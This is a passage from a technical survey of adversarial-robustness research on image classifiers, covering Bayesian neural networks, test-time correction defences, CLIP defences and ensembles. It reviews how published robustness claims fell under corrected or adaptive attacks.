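*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), by largely the same group, describes the final cancellation as a conjecture in the earlier work and proves it under an extra assumption. An infinitely wide BNN with independent Gaussian priors behaves like a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between x and the training inputs. For ordinary fully connected networks, the similarity to a training input x′ depends only on x·x, x·x′ and x′·x′. Suppose all the data, including x, lie in a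 flat subspace and v is a unit vector at right angles to it. Moving x a distance t along v leaves x·x′ unchanged, because v·x′ = 0, and adds only t² to x·x. The average prediction therefore has zero slope at x in that direction.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The network is infinitely wide, and its loss is close to zero on all real inputs, not only on the training set.
- The prediction averages over the exact posterior. Carbone and colleagues thought that variational inference might still provide good protection, but they had no proof.
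- The 2022 proof needs data in a flat subspace, which photographs do not form. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately when only nearby training images influence a prediction.

Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem covers only the gradient at real inputs. The t² term can still change the prediction at a finite distance, and PGD usually starts from a random point off the manifold. An attacker would also see a zero gradient under gradient masking, so the theorem alone cannot show that adversarial examples are absent.

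Bortolussi and colleagues observed the cancellation in a setting close to the theory, a small regression problem with two inputs where all the data lay on a line. With HMC, the average slope at right angles to the line fell from 0.056 for a network with 16 hidden units to 0.013 for one with 512. The slope also fell with greater width under ordinary training, from 0.434 to 0.123.

### The reported robustness on images

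Carbone and colleagues then tested BNNs on 500 images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The MNIST networks had a clean accuracy of about 95%. With an l-infinity budget of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was 97.0% for HMC and 93.8% for variational inference. Random noise that raised or lowered each pixel by the full 0.1 reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%.

Carbone and colleagues took PGD's weakness as support for their theory, since vanishing gradients would give the attack no direction to follow. But random noise within the same perturbation budget showed that the network's robust accuracy was at most 85.0%. Random noise also lowered accuracy more than PGD did in both Fashion-MNIST tests, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

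Feng and colleagues examined the released code, corrected the attack and obtained very different results on MNIST:

| Method | Reported accuracy under PGD, budget 0.1 (%) | Clean accuracy in re-test (%) | One-step attack in re-test, budget 0.3 (%) | PGD in re-test, budget 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 97.0 | 95.89 | 11.62 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 93.8 | 97.35 | 51.45 | 0.07 |

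The re-test used three times the original budget, so the corrections may not explain the whole drop. However, a budget of 0.3 is standard for MNIST, and the networks had almost no robustness at that budget.

### Three errors in the attack

The first error was applying softmax twice. Softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities, and standard attack software applies it automatically because it is designed to take raw scores. But a BNN has to average probabilities, so it has already applied softmax to each network's scores. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 for one digit and 0 for the others into 0.23 and 0.085. The loss then stays between 1.46 and 2.46 however confident the prediction, which weakens the attack.

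The second error was numerical. The networks' scores were so large that the gradient became exactly zero for many images. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while preparing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network. Croce and Hein had used a similar fix against an ordinary CIFAR-10 defence.

The third error was to average the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of attacking the averaged prediction. Suppose that there are two classes and two sampled networks, which give the true class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The averaged probability is 0.50, so the loss of the mean is −log 0.50, or 0.69. The separate losses are 0.01 and 4.61, so the mean loss is 2.31. The table compares two changes the attacker could make next:

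| Probabilities of the true class | Mean loss | Averaged probability | Loss of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 (start) | 2.31 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 and 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.495 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 and 0.01 | 2.65 | 0.255 | 1.37 |

The mean loss rewards the attacker for making an already fooled network even more wrong, although this barely affects the BNN's prediction. The loss of the mean rewards fooling the network that is still right, which is what changes the label. The gradients show the same difference. If pᵢ is network i's probability for the true class and p̄ is the average, then

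∇(−log p̄) = Σᵢ (pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ) ∇(−log pᵢ)

The correct attack therefore weights the first network's gradient by 0.99 and the second's by 0.01, while the faulty attack weights each by one half. Expectation over transformation works here only if the attacker averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

Feng and colleagues found related mistakes in the evaluation of a regularisation method that Jiaru Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. The evaluation computed each gradient from one randomly chosen network and used a PGD step size of 10,000, so every step moved the image to the edge of the perturbation budget. On MNIST with a budget of 0.16, accuracy was 11.38% under the original attack and 4.22% under the corrected one.

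Anyone testing a BNN can avoid these problems by checking that softmax runs only once, watching for zero gradients and attacking the averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues also advise keeping dropout on during the test but fixing the normalisation layers, which otherwise use statistics from the test batch. If the BNN still seems robust at a large budget, the tester should attack an ordinary network with weights drawn from the posterior.

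### Bayesian and ordinary networks under the same attack

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD, averaging the predictions of ten sampled networks at each step. The CIFAR-10 results are for a ResNet-18 at 8/255. One of the methods, function-space variational inference, approximates a distribution over the functions a network can compute instead of over its weights.

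| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | One-step attack (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| Variational inference | 94.75 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| Function-space variational inference | 93.48 | 43.85 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary network | 93.46 | 23.95 | 4.74 |

All three Bayesian methods look better than the ordinary network under the one-step attack, but the advantage disappears under PGD. HMC required too much computation for this network. On MNIST, with a perturbation size of 0.3, a small convolutional network trained with HMC kept 0.57% accuracy, compared with 1.10% for the ordinary version. How a large network trained with HMC would perform is unknown.

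The evidence is less settled at smaller budgets. Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for BNNs at these budgets, though accuracy varied a lot with the random seed and training settings. A revised version of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper still reports a large advantage on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Accuracy under PGD was 33.4% for an ordinary network, 50.8% for variational inference and 86.4% for HMC. The variational inference figure is far below the 93.8% reported in 2020, although the two results used different networks.

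The revised tests still average gradients, so a better attack might reduce the advantage further. Bortolussi and colleagues also tried ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients, and again found BNNs harder to fool. But ZOO estimates the gradient from small changes in the output, so it may work poorly for the same reasons as PGD if the output is nearly flat around the image.

Feng and colleagues accept the theorem for the infinite limit but argue that it does not explain the results reported for real networks. Carbone and colleagues had acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the limit.

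The re-test also suggests that a BNN's uncertainty is not a reliable sign of an attack. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, rejected the most uncertain ones in stages and averaged the accuracy on the rest. Random rejection would score about 50%, and a perfect detector 87.5%. On CIFAR-10, the three Bayesian methods scored only 20% to 23% under PGD because their uncertainty was lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, even though the attack was designed only to change the label. HMC did better on MNIST, at 63%, so a more accurate posterior may give more useful uncertainty even when it does not stop the attack from changing the label.

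### Adding adversarial training

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, had already concluded that a plain BNN offers no defence, and combined it with adversarial training. Their method chooses q, the distribution over weights, to maximise

Σ min E_q[log p(y|x + δ, w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The sum is over the training images, and the minimum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. The procedure is the same as ordinary adversarial training, except that PGD uses newly drawn weights at every step and training adjusts the mean and spread of each weight.

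Liu and colleagues argued that adversarial training limits how sharply the loss changes around training images, but that this limit carries over poorly to new images. They expected random weights to help it carry over. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.035, about 9/255, their method, Adv-BNN, had 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 31.1% for ordinary adversarial training. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 79.7% and 80.3%. Adv-BNN stores twice as many values as an ordinary network and needs 10 to 20 passes for each prediction.

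They also ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps and found little further drop in accuracy. But each step still used only one draw of the weights. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, averaged the gradient over several draws instead and repeated the test on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Original attack, 0.035 (%) | Averaged attack, 0.035 (%) | Averaged attack, 0.07 (%) |
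|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN | 59.9 | 37.6 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2 | 38.2 | 31.2 | 13.4 |

Zimmermann found better training settings for an ordinary adversarially trained network, which then kept 30.6% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.035 and 10.8% at 0.07. Most of the apparent benefit of the Bayesian weights had therefore come from a weak attack and a poorly tuned baseline. The original Adv-BNN had higher clean accuracy than the retuned network, which had 53.9%. Adv-BNN retrained on the stronger attack was slightly more robust than the retuned network, but Zimmermann thought the choice of settings might explain the difference.

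The remaining figures may still be too high, because Zimmermann averaged the gradients of the losses, which is the weaker of the two objectives. He could not test CIFAR-10 because of problems with the released code, so the original 45.4% has not been checked in the same way.

Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, found another weakness in Adv-BNN. A network's posterior usually has many separate peaks, each representing a different way to fit the data, but adversarial training can make the approximate posterior collapse onto one peak. The sampled networks then become so similar that averaging them adds little. Doan and colleagues keep the sampled networks different from one another and add a training objective that makes the network learn similar information from clean and adversarial images. They report up to 20% more robustness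 under PGD than ordinary adversarial training or Adv-BNN.

Feng and colleagues object that neither method performs true Bayesian inference. Both replace the training data with adversarial examples that change as the network learns, so the result no longer approximates the posterior for the original data. This removes the theoretical reason to trust the network's uncertainty, though it does not make the predicted label less robust. They also found the double softmax and averaged gradients in the code for a certified training method by Wicker and colleagues (2021). Without those errors, the method's reported 40% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with HMC would be around 6%.

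### Bayesian defences that model the attacker

Other researchers treat the attack as uncertain, as well as the weights. In *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, Ye and Zhu (2018) replaced the single worst case with a distribution over adversarial data, and alternated between sampling the data and sampling the weights. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) proved that no single joint distribution could produce both sampling rules. The procedure therefore does not sample from a valid posterior, though it may still work in practice.

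Arce and colleagues model the attacker as a probability distribution p(x′|x, w), the chance that an attacker facing a network with weights w turns the clean input x into x′. During training, one version of their defence treats each label as if it came from an unseen attacked copy of the image, drawn from this distribution, and learns weights that predict well on average over the possible copies. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one certain attack and one set of weights.

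Another version works at prediction time. It treats the training images as candidates for the clean image from which the input was made, and weights each candidate's prediction by the probability that an attack would have turned that candidate into the input. This resembles a nearest-neighbour vote, and it too requires storing the whole training set.

The experiments used MNIST with an l2 budget of 2 and 50 steps of PGD:

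| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BNN without a defence | 96 | 6 |
| Adversarial training with one-step attacks | 87 | 14 |
| The same mix of clean and attacked images, with random noise added to the attack | 96 | 67 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97 | 70 |
| Correction at prediction time | 89 | 81 |

The Bayesian network's large gain is over an adversarially trained baseline that learned only from one-step attacks. In Sitawarin and Wagner's MNIST tests, fooling an adversarially trained network took an average l2 change of 2.83, so if the pixel scales match, the baseline's 14% at a budget of 2 is far below what good adversarial training achieves. The Bayesian network's training mixture also included PGD, the kind of attack used in the test. The experiments did not include AutoAttack or colour photographs. They show that training on varied attacks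 improves a weak form of adversarial training, but not that the Bayesian version beats a strong one.

An attacker may also want to change a BNN's stated uncertainty without changing its label, for example to make a doubtful medical prediction look certain. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops gradient attacks that can alter either a single prediction or the whole distribution of predictions. Robust accuracy does not measure changes in uncertainty that leave the label the same.

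So far, formal guarantees for Bayesian models under attack exist in settings much simpler than neural networks. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) includes the worst-case perturbation in the loss that defines the posterior, and bounds the resulting linear model's average error on new data under attack. The bounds do not certify a radius around each input.

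## Consistency checks and correction at test time

The defences in this section try to restore relations that hold for natural images and that an attack usually disturbs when it aims only to change the label. For example, a photograph of a horse still shows a horse when flipped or cropped at the edges, so a classifier should give every copy the same label. Other relations link two tasks, such as labelling an image and recognising which crops come from the same picture, or link an image to the network's own reconstruction of it.

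Consistency regularisation penalises the network during training whenever such a relation fails, which adds no computation at prediction time. Test-time correction starts from a trained network and changes the incoming image, or the network's internal state, until the relation holds again. This correction needs no label, so the defender can run it on any input, but it can make a prediction hundreds of times slower.

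### Training for agreement between copies

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, added a consistency term to adversarial training. They wanted to prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls. Their method treats each training image x, with label y, as follows:

1. Draw two random transformations, T₁ and T₂, from a varied collection that includes flips, crops and blanked-out squares.
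2. Run PGD separately on the two transformed copies to find perturbations δ₁ and δ₂.
3. Compute the network's class probabilities for the two attacked copies, p₁ and p₂, after dividing the logits by 0.5 to make the probabilities more extreme.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss

½ [ L(T₁(x) + δ₁, y) + L(T₂(x) + δ₂, y) ] + λ · JS(p₁ ‖ p₂)

The first part is ordinary adversarial training on two copies. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities lie from their average and is zero when they are equal. If the network gives "dog" and "cat" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for one copy and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, the divergence is 0.09. Dividing the logits by 0.5 raises the divergence to 0.24, so the same disagreement adds more to the loss. The weight λ was 1 in most experiments.

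Tack and colleagues found that 77% of successful attacks led the network to the wrong class it already considered most likely for the clean image. The direction of an attack therefore carries information about the image, and this information should survive a flip or a crop. This is a reason to require agreement between attacked copies instead of clean ones. Requiring clean copies to agree raised clean accuracy to 88.0% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 55.2% to 53.1%, while requiring attacked copies to agree raised accuracy under PGD to 56.4%.

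The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For each network, the last column gives results for the training checkpoint that did best under a short PGD attack.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy, end of training (%) | AutoAttack, end of training (%) | AutoAttack, best saved version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 84.57 | 40.43 | 47.63 |
| The same with consistency | 86.45 | 48.57 | 49.05 |
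| WideResNet-34-10, adversarial training | 86.37 | 45.62 | 51.24 |
| The same with consistency | 89.82 | 52.36 | 54.08 |

The ResNet-18 gains eight points at the end of training, but only 1.4 points over a baseline whose training stopped at the right time. Most of the benefit therefore comes from protecting against training for too long, although the higher clean accuracy is also useful.

Even the larger gain came mostly from using more varied transformations than the baselines, which used only crops and flips. When Tack and colleagues added their changes one at a time, the transformations alone raised accuracy under PGD from 44.9% to 55.2%, and the consistency term added another 1.2 points. The exact form of the term seems to matter little. *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (2021) reports 56.7% under 20-step PGD with a different consistency loss, compared with 56.5%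 for the Jensen–Shannon version.

### Reversing an attack with a self-supervised loss

In *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) corrected the image instead of the network. Running PGD backwards would require the correct label, which a defender doesn't have, so the method uses a self-supervised task, with answers that come from the images themselves.

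The task is to recognise which altered copies come from the same image. A small added network turns each copy into a list of features z. For two copies i and j of one image, the contrastive loss is

L_s = −log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/0.2) / Σₖ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/0.2) ]

Here cos measures how closely two lists of features point in the same direction, and the sum also includes copies of other images. With one other image, the loss is about 0.02 if the matching copies have a similarity of 0.9 and the other image has a similarity of 0.1. If an attack changes these similarities to 0.5 and 0.4, the loss rises to 0.47. Mao and colleagues found that ordinary attacks on the label raised this loss, even though the attacks were not designed to.

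The correction lowers the loss again:

1. Add a little random noise to the incoming image.
2. Compute the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to the image, and take a small step that lowers the loss.
3. Pull the image back to within 16/255 of the version that arrived, which is twice the attacker's budget.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 40 times, then classify the result with the original network.

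Mao and colleagues applied this correction to networks that were already adversarially trained. For one WideResNet on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 62.3% to 64.6% under PGD and from 60.2% to 67.8% under AutoAttack. The corrected network appeared to withstand AutoAttack better than plain PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger test.

Mao and colleagues had prepared these attacks on the network without the correction. They also tried a defence-aware attack that maximised L_c − λ_s L_s, where L_c is the classification loss. A larger λ_s makes the attacked image look more natural on the self-supervised task, which leaves the correction less to repair but also weakens the attack on the classification. The attack was strongest when λ_s was zero, so they concluded that attackers face a "lose-lose situation" and do better to ignore the defence.

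This attack did not trace the image through the 40 correction steps. It tried to produce an image with nothing for the correction to fix, whereas a more direct attack would look for an image that is misclassified after correction. Mao and colleagues also prove that restoring the right self-supervised answer raises an upper bound on accuracy, but the proof does not show that the correction restores that answer against the more direct attack.

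### Reconstruction, blending and added confidence

CNN-F, a convolutional network with generative feedback, checks an image against its own reconstruction. A forward pass predicts a label, and a generative model then runs backwards through the layers to reconstruct the features an image with that label should have. The network classifies again using the reconstruction, and repeats the cycle until the label and features are consistent. Each cycle adds a backward and a forward pass.

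Mixup inference, which Pang, Xu and Zhu proposed in 2020, blends the input with K randomly chosen clean images s₁, …, s_K and averages the predictions:

(1/K) Σₖ f(λx + (1 − λ)sₖ)

With λ = 0.5, each blend contains only half of the attacker's perturbation. The network must be trained on blended images so that its output for a blend lies roughly between its outputs for the two originals. The method requires K forward passes. An attacker can apply EOT to the random blends. Mixup inference was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

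The anti-adversary defence makes the network more confident in whatever label it first predicts. If ŷ is that label, the defence looks for a nearby image

x′ = argmin L(f(x′), ŷ)

by taking two gradient steps, which makes a prediction eight times slower. Its designers reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But if the attack has already changed the label, the correction only strengthens the mistake. Any measured gain must come from gradient masking, because higher confidence flattens the loss.

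### Nine defences under stronger attacks

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation during prediction. They compared each defence with its static model, which is the same network without the test-time step. They used CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, except for the defence that adds offsets to the network's activations, which they tested at 2/255.

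| What the defence does at test time | Slowdown | Reported accuracy (%) | Accuracy in re-test (%) | Static model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 2× | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Adds offsets to internal activations | 59× | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once (Hedge Defense) | 46× | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Raises confidence in the first label (anti-adversary) | 8× | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
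| Makes two altered copies agree | 518× | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Takes one step towards "clean", as judged by a second network | 4× | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Lowers a second network's estimate that the image is adversarial (AID-purifier) | 40× | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Lowers the contrastive loss (Mao and colleagues) | 407× | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 176× | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

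The 34.5% is Croce and colleagues' own reproduction of the original test, which had given about 50%.

Five of the static models were already robust, and no defence improved on any of them. Four defences made the model weaker, though most of the tests used 1,000 images, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. AID-purifier's loss of 5.5 points is less likely to be. The other four defences started from models with little or no robustness, and only the generative one gained much. Its robust accuracy of 33.7% is still well below what adversarial training achieves on a ResNet-18 without slowing inference.

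Croce and colleagues tested contrastive correction on 50 images at a time instead of the original 512, because of limited hardware. This may have hurt the defence, but the effect was probably small, since attacks prepared on the static model gave almost the same results as in the original paper. The released code took its "other images" from the same batch of attacked images. When Croce and colleagues used separate images hidden from the attacker, the correction brought no improvement even against attacks prepared on the static model.

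### How to attack a defence that optimises

In the attack that takes the least computation, the attacker ignores the correction, prepares images on the static model and submits them to the full defence. Several of the original papers had used AutoAttack for this, which made their defences look stronger than they were. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails or when the model already misclassifies the image, so if the static model is robust, most of the images it returns are unaltered. This explains why Mao and colleagues' defence seemed to do better against AutoAttack than against PGD.

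Croce and colleagues instead submitted the image with the highest loss, even if it had not fooled the static model. The defence that solves a differential equation had 60.9% accuracy on images from AutoAttack and 52.2% on the highest-loss images.

To exploit the correction itself, an attacker needs a gradient through it. If the correction is short, ordinary software can compute this gradient exactly. The exact gradient was enough against the defence that takes one step towards "clean", and against the generative defence once the attack also averaged over 200 noise draws. For longer corrections, the attacker can use the simplest form of BPDA, which takes the gradient at the final, corrected image.

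This approximation gets worse as the correction gets longer. For the defence that makes two altered copies agree, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients at all the images x₁, …, x_T that the correction passes through:

(1/T) Σₜ ∇L(f(xₜ), y)

The attack then pushes every intermediate image towards a wrong label, not only the last. After 1,000 steps of this attack, accuracy was 3.7%.

The attacker can also simplify the defence while preparing the attack. Hedge Defense takes 20 correction steps, but Croce and colleagues found perturbations using a five-step copy and then tested them on the full version. For the defence that adds offsets to activations, they held the offsets fixed when computing each gradient. With the same 20-step PGD, this lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a self-tuning version of PGD lowered it further to 5.6%.

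Testing the anti-adversary defence required no gradients. Under an attack that uses only the final label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Adversarial images made against the model without the defence lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

Croce and colleagues also advise that an adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as one that ignores the defence. Mao and colleagues took the failure of their adaptive attack as evidence of robustness, but it was better evidence that the attack was weak.

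Despite these results, Croce and colleagues consider test-time defences promising because a static network applies the same fixed weights to every input, while an adaptive one can respond to the particular image. Similar methods already help with natural changes such as blur and noise. Croce and colleagues also suggest that the extra computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more. This remains a hope for now, since the defender has to do the extra computation for every input, while the attacker does it only for the few worth attacking.

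### Test-time defences for CLIP

CLIP has revived interest in these methods. It classifies an image by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". The model learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, so repeating that training with adversarial examples would take a great deal of computation. Fine-tuning it on adversarial examples from a smaller dataset damages its ability to generalise. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports tests in which one such fine-tuning method lowered average clean accuracy on 16 datasets from 61.5% to 40.3%.

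Xing and colleagues' own defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), relies on an effect they call false stability. If f(x) is the image's list of features and n is small random noise, they measure

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Adversarial images have an unusually low τ, as if the attack had pushed them into a spot that is hard to leave. When τ is below 0.2, TTC uses PGD to find a change of at most 4/255 that moves the features as far as possible from their starting point. Otherwise it only adds the noise. Against attacks with a budget of 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. At 4/255, it raised average accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points.

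The attacker in these tests knew CLIP's weights but not the defence. *FPT-Noise* (2025), which reports an average gain of 52 points at 1/255, makes the same assumption. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) defends it as realistic because CLIP is public, while the defence running on a given system is not. But under Carlini and colleagues' rules, a published defence does not count as a secret, because it is easy to guess and hard to replace.

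Choosing the strength of the correction is also difficult, because a defender does not know in advance how strong the attack will be. Xing and colleagues needed more correction steps against stronger attacks, but too many steps harm images with small perturbations. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing defences degrade sharply as attacks strengthen. It sets the correction for each image by comparing how far weak and strong noise move the image's features.

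*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) corrects an image's features directly instead of searching over pixels. It flips and rotates the image to make five copies and compares each copy's features with the original's. If the five differences point in nearly the same direction, the defence treats the image as adversarial and shifts its features along the average difference. Under PGD at 4/255, accuracy averaged 80.9% across 13 datasets.

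That figure exceeds the defence's clean accuracy of 60.2%, so it cannot be true robustness, because an attacker can always submit the unaltered image. Su and Balogh found that standard PGD pushes the features directly away from the correct class, so the perturbation reveals the label. When they raised the budget to 127.5/255, enough to turn every image grey, accuracy on six datasets rose from 81.4% to 88.7%. When they instead used PGD to target a particular wrong class, accuracy fell to 35.4%.

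They then designed two adaptive attacks. One was designed to avoid triggering the correction, and left 24.3% accuracy. The other triggers it and maximises the loss of the whole process, including the correction, and left 7.2%. They ran corresponding attacks on TTC, which left 2.8% and 1.3%, so exploiting the correction worked better than avoiding it for both defences.

*Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BaP, the most recent of these defences to come with an adaptive test. A backdoor normally makes a model respond to an attacker's secret trigger. In BaP, the defender edits one layer of CLIP so that the typical shift caused by an attack produces a strong signal p(x). If p(x) exceeds a threshold τ of 1.93, the defence takes two gradient steps away from the image's current features and one towards the features of clean images. This raised average accuracy under attack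 at 1/255 from 1.0% to 52.3% across 16 datasets. A clean image takes 3.75 milliseconds to classify, compared with 3.37 for plain CLIP, but a corrected one takes about 57.

Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack maximises

CE(f(x), y) − β · max{p(x) − τ, 0}

where f is the edited model. The second term penalises the attack for setting off the detector. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 27.2% with β = 0.1. It was 34.7% with β = 1, because the attack then gave too much weight to hiding.

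| Defence | Test | Attack that ignores the correction (%) | Strongest adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Six datasets, 4/255 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| ATAC | Six datasets, 4/255 | 76.7 | 7.2 |
| BaP | ImageNet, 1/255 | 39.6 | 27.2 |

BaP's last figure looks much better than the others, but the budget was a quarter of the size and the attack took only ten steps. The attack also resembles the weaker of Su and Balogh's two strategies, since it tries to avoid the correction and never computes a gradient through it. The correction has only three steps, so averaging the gradients over the intermediate images, as Croce and colleagues did, would take little compute. The 27.2% is an upper limit on BaP's robust accuracy, and apparently only its designers have tested the defence with an adaptive attack so far.

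## Ensembles, output codes and extra classes

An ensemble classifies an input with several networks and combines their answers, usually by averaging their probabilities or taking a majority vote. The defence works if a perturbation that fools one network does not fool the others. Bayesian neural networks also average the predictions of many networks, but they sample the weights from a posterior distribution.

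Other defences change what a network outputs. Error-correcting codes give each class a string of bits, Max-Mahalanobis training gives each class a fixed point in feature space, and dummy-class defences give each class a second output meant for attacked images.

### What different members could add

The linear classifier with 1,000 weights of ±0.01 shows how much robustness an ensemble could gain. Suppose three such classifiers each give an input a score of 0.2. Averaging their scores is the same as using one classifier with their average weights. If all three have the same weights, ‖w‖₁ is still 10, and the label stays the same under any change below 0.02 per entry, as with a single classifier.

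Now suppose the signs of the three classifiers' weights agree only about as often as they would by chance. For a quarter of the entries, all three weights match and their average is ±0.01. For the rest, two weights cancel and the average is ±0.0033. This makes ‖w‖₁ equal to 5, so the ensemble withstands changes of up to 0.04. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of classifiers, so doubling the gain again takes about four times as many.

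### Why attacks transfer between members

Members of a real ensemble are much more alike than this. They learn the same labels from the same images, so they tend to rely on the same features. For example, two linear classifiers with similar weights have nearly the same worst-case perturbation, ε · sign(w).

Training each member of an ensemble on images transformed in a different way does not remove the similarity between members. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studied such ensembles. When the transformations were reversible, such as flips, shifts and quarter turns, adversarial images made with PGD against one member fooled another 59.7% of the time on average. Attacking a single member lowered the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6%.

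Ensembles with irreversible transformations, such as compression and blurring, kept about 50% accuracy, but adding more members made little difference. Liao and colleagues concluded that the transformations provided most of the robustness. The 50% figure may be too high because it was measured on transferred adversarial images, not with an attack on the full ensemble.

A white-box attacker can treat the ensemble as one large network and compute the gradient of its combined prediction, so the attack does not have to rely on transfer.

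### Combining weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. Feature squeezing compares the predictions for an image before and after reducing its colour levels and smoothing it, and raises an alarm if they differ. The specialist ensemble has one network for all ten digits and 20 others that each handle only some of them. The third combination raises an alarm if any of three unrelated detectors does. The table gives the average l2 change that an attacker who knew the defence needed:

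| Combination | Data | No defence | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialist ensemble | MNIST | 3.65 | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

The specialist figures are higher than the other MNIST baseline because those attacks had to produce a chosen wrong label with very high confidence.

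The largest gain came mainly from reducing MNIST images to pure black and white, which alone raised the required change to 3.86. Adding smoothing raised it by another 23%. On CIFAR-10, all the required changes remained too small to see.

Transfer between the three detectors helps explain why they added so little. Images made to evade either of the two stronger detectors also evaded the weakest one more than 90% of the time. Between the two stronger detectors, the rate was 43% in one direction and 51% in the other.

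### Training members to disagree about the wrong classes

Members that disagree about the correct class make the ensemble less accurate. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, therefore encouraged disagreement only about the wrong classes. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), trains all the members together to minimise

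Σₖ CE(Fₖ, y) − α H(F̄) − β log D

Here Fₖ is member k's list of class probabilities, F̄ is the average of these lists, and CE is the cross-entropy for the correct label y. The entropy H is higher when the probabilities in F̄ are more evenly spread. D measures the members' diversity. It is the squared volume that their lists span after the correct class is removed from each list and the remaining numbers are scaled, as a vector, to length 1.

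For two members, D is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. Suppose both label an image "dog". The first gives "cat" 0.08 and "horse" 0.06, while the second gives "cat" 0.06 and "horse" 0.08. The cosine is then 0.96, and D is only about 0.08. If instead the first member gives all its leftover probability to "cat" and the second gives all of its to "horse", D reaches its maximum of 1.

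The entropy term is necessary because without it the best solution gives the correct class a probability of 1, so the members' predictions for the wrong classes cannot differ. With both terms, the best solution for three members and ten classes has each member put its remaining probability on three wrong classes that the other members don't use. Pang and colleagues hoped that an attack that pushed one member towards "cat" would then fail to push the others the same way. However, training imposes these differences only on unaltered images and does not directly control the predictions for slightly altered ones.

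The experiments with adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training used an ensemble of three small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. ADP made each network less accurate but slightly lowered the ensemble's clean error, from 6.78% to 6.56%. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255, the ensemble had 48.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 23.4% without ADP. Training took only about 10% longer.

### A better search removes the gain

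Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the ensemble seemed to beat adversarial training. At a budget of 0.02, its accuracy was 31.0% under PGD without a random start, compared with 27.8% for an adversarially trained ensemble. They thought this unlikely for a method that never trained on attacked images.

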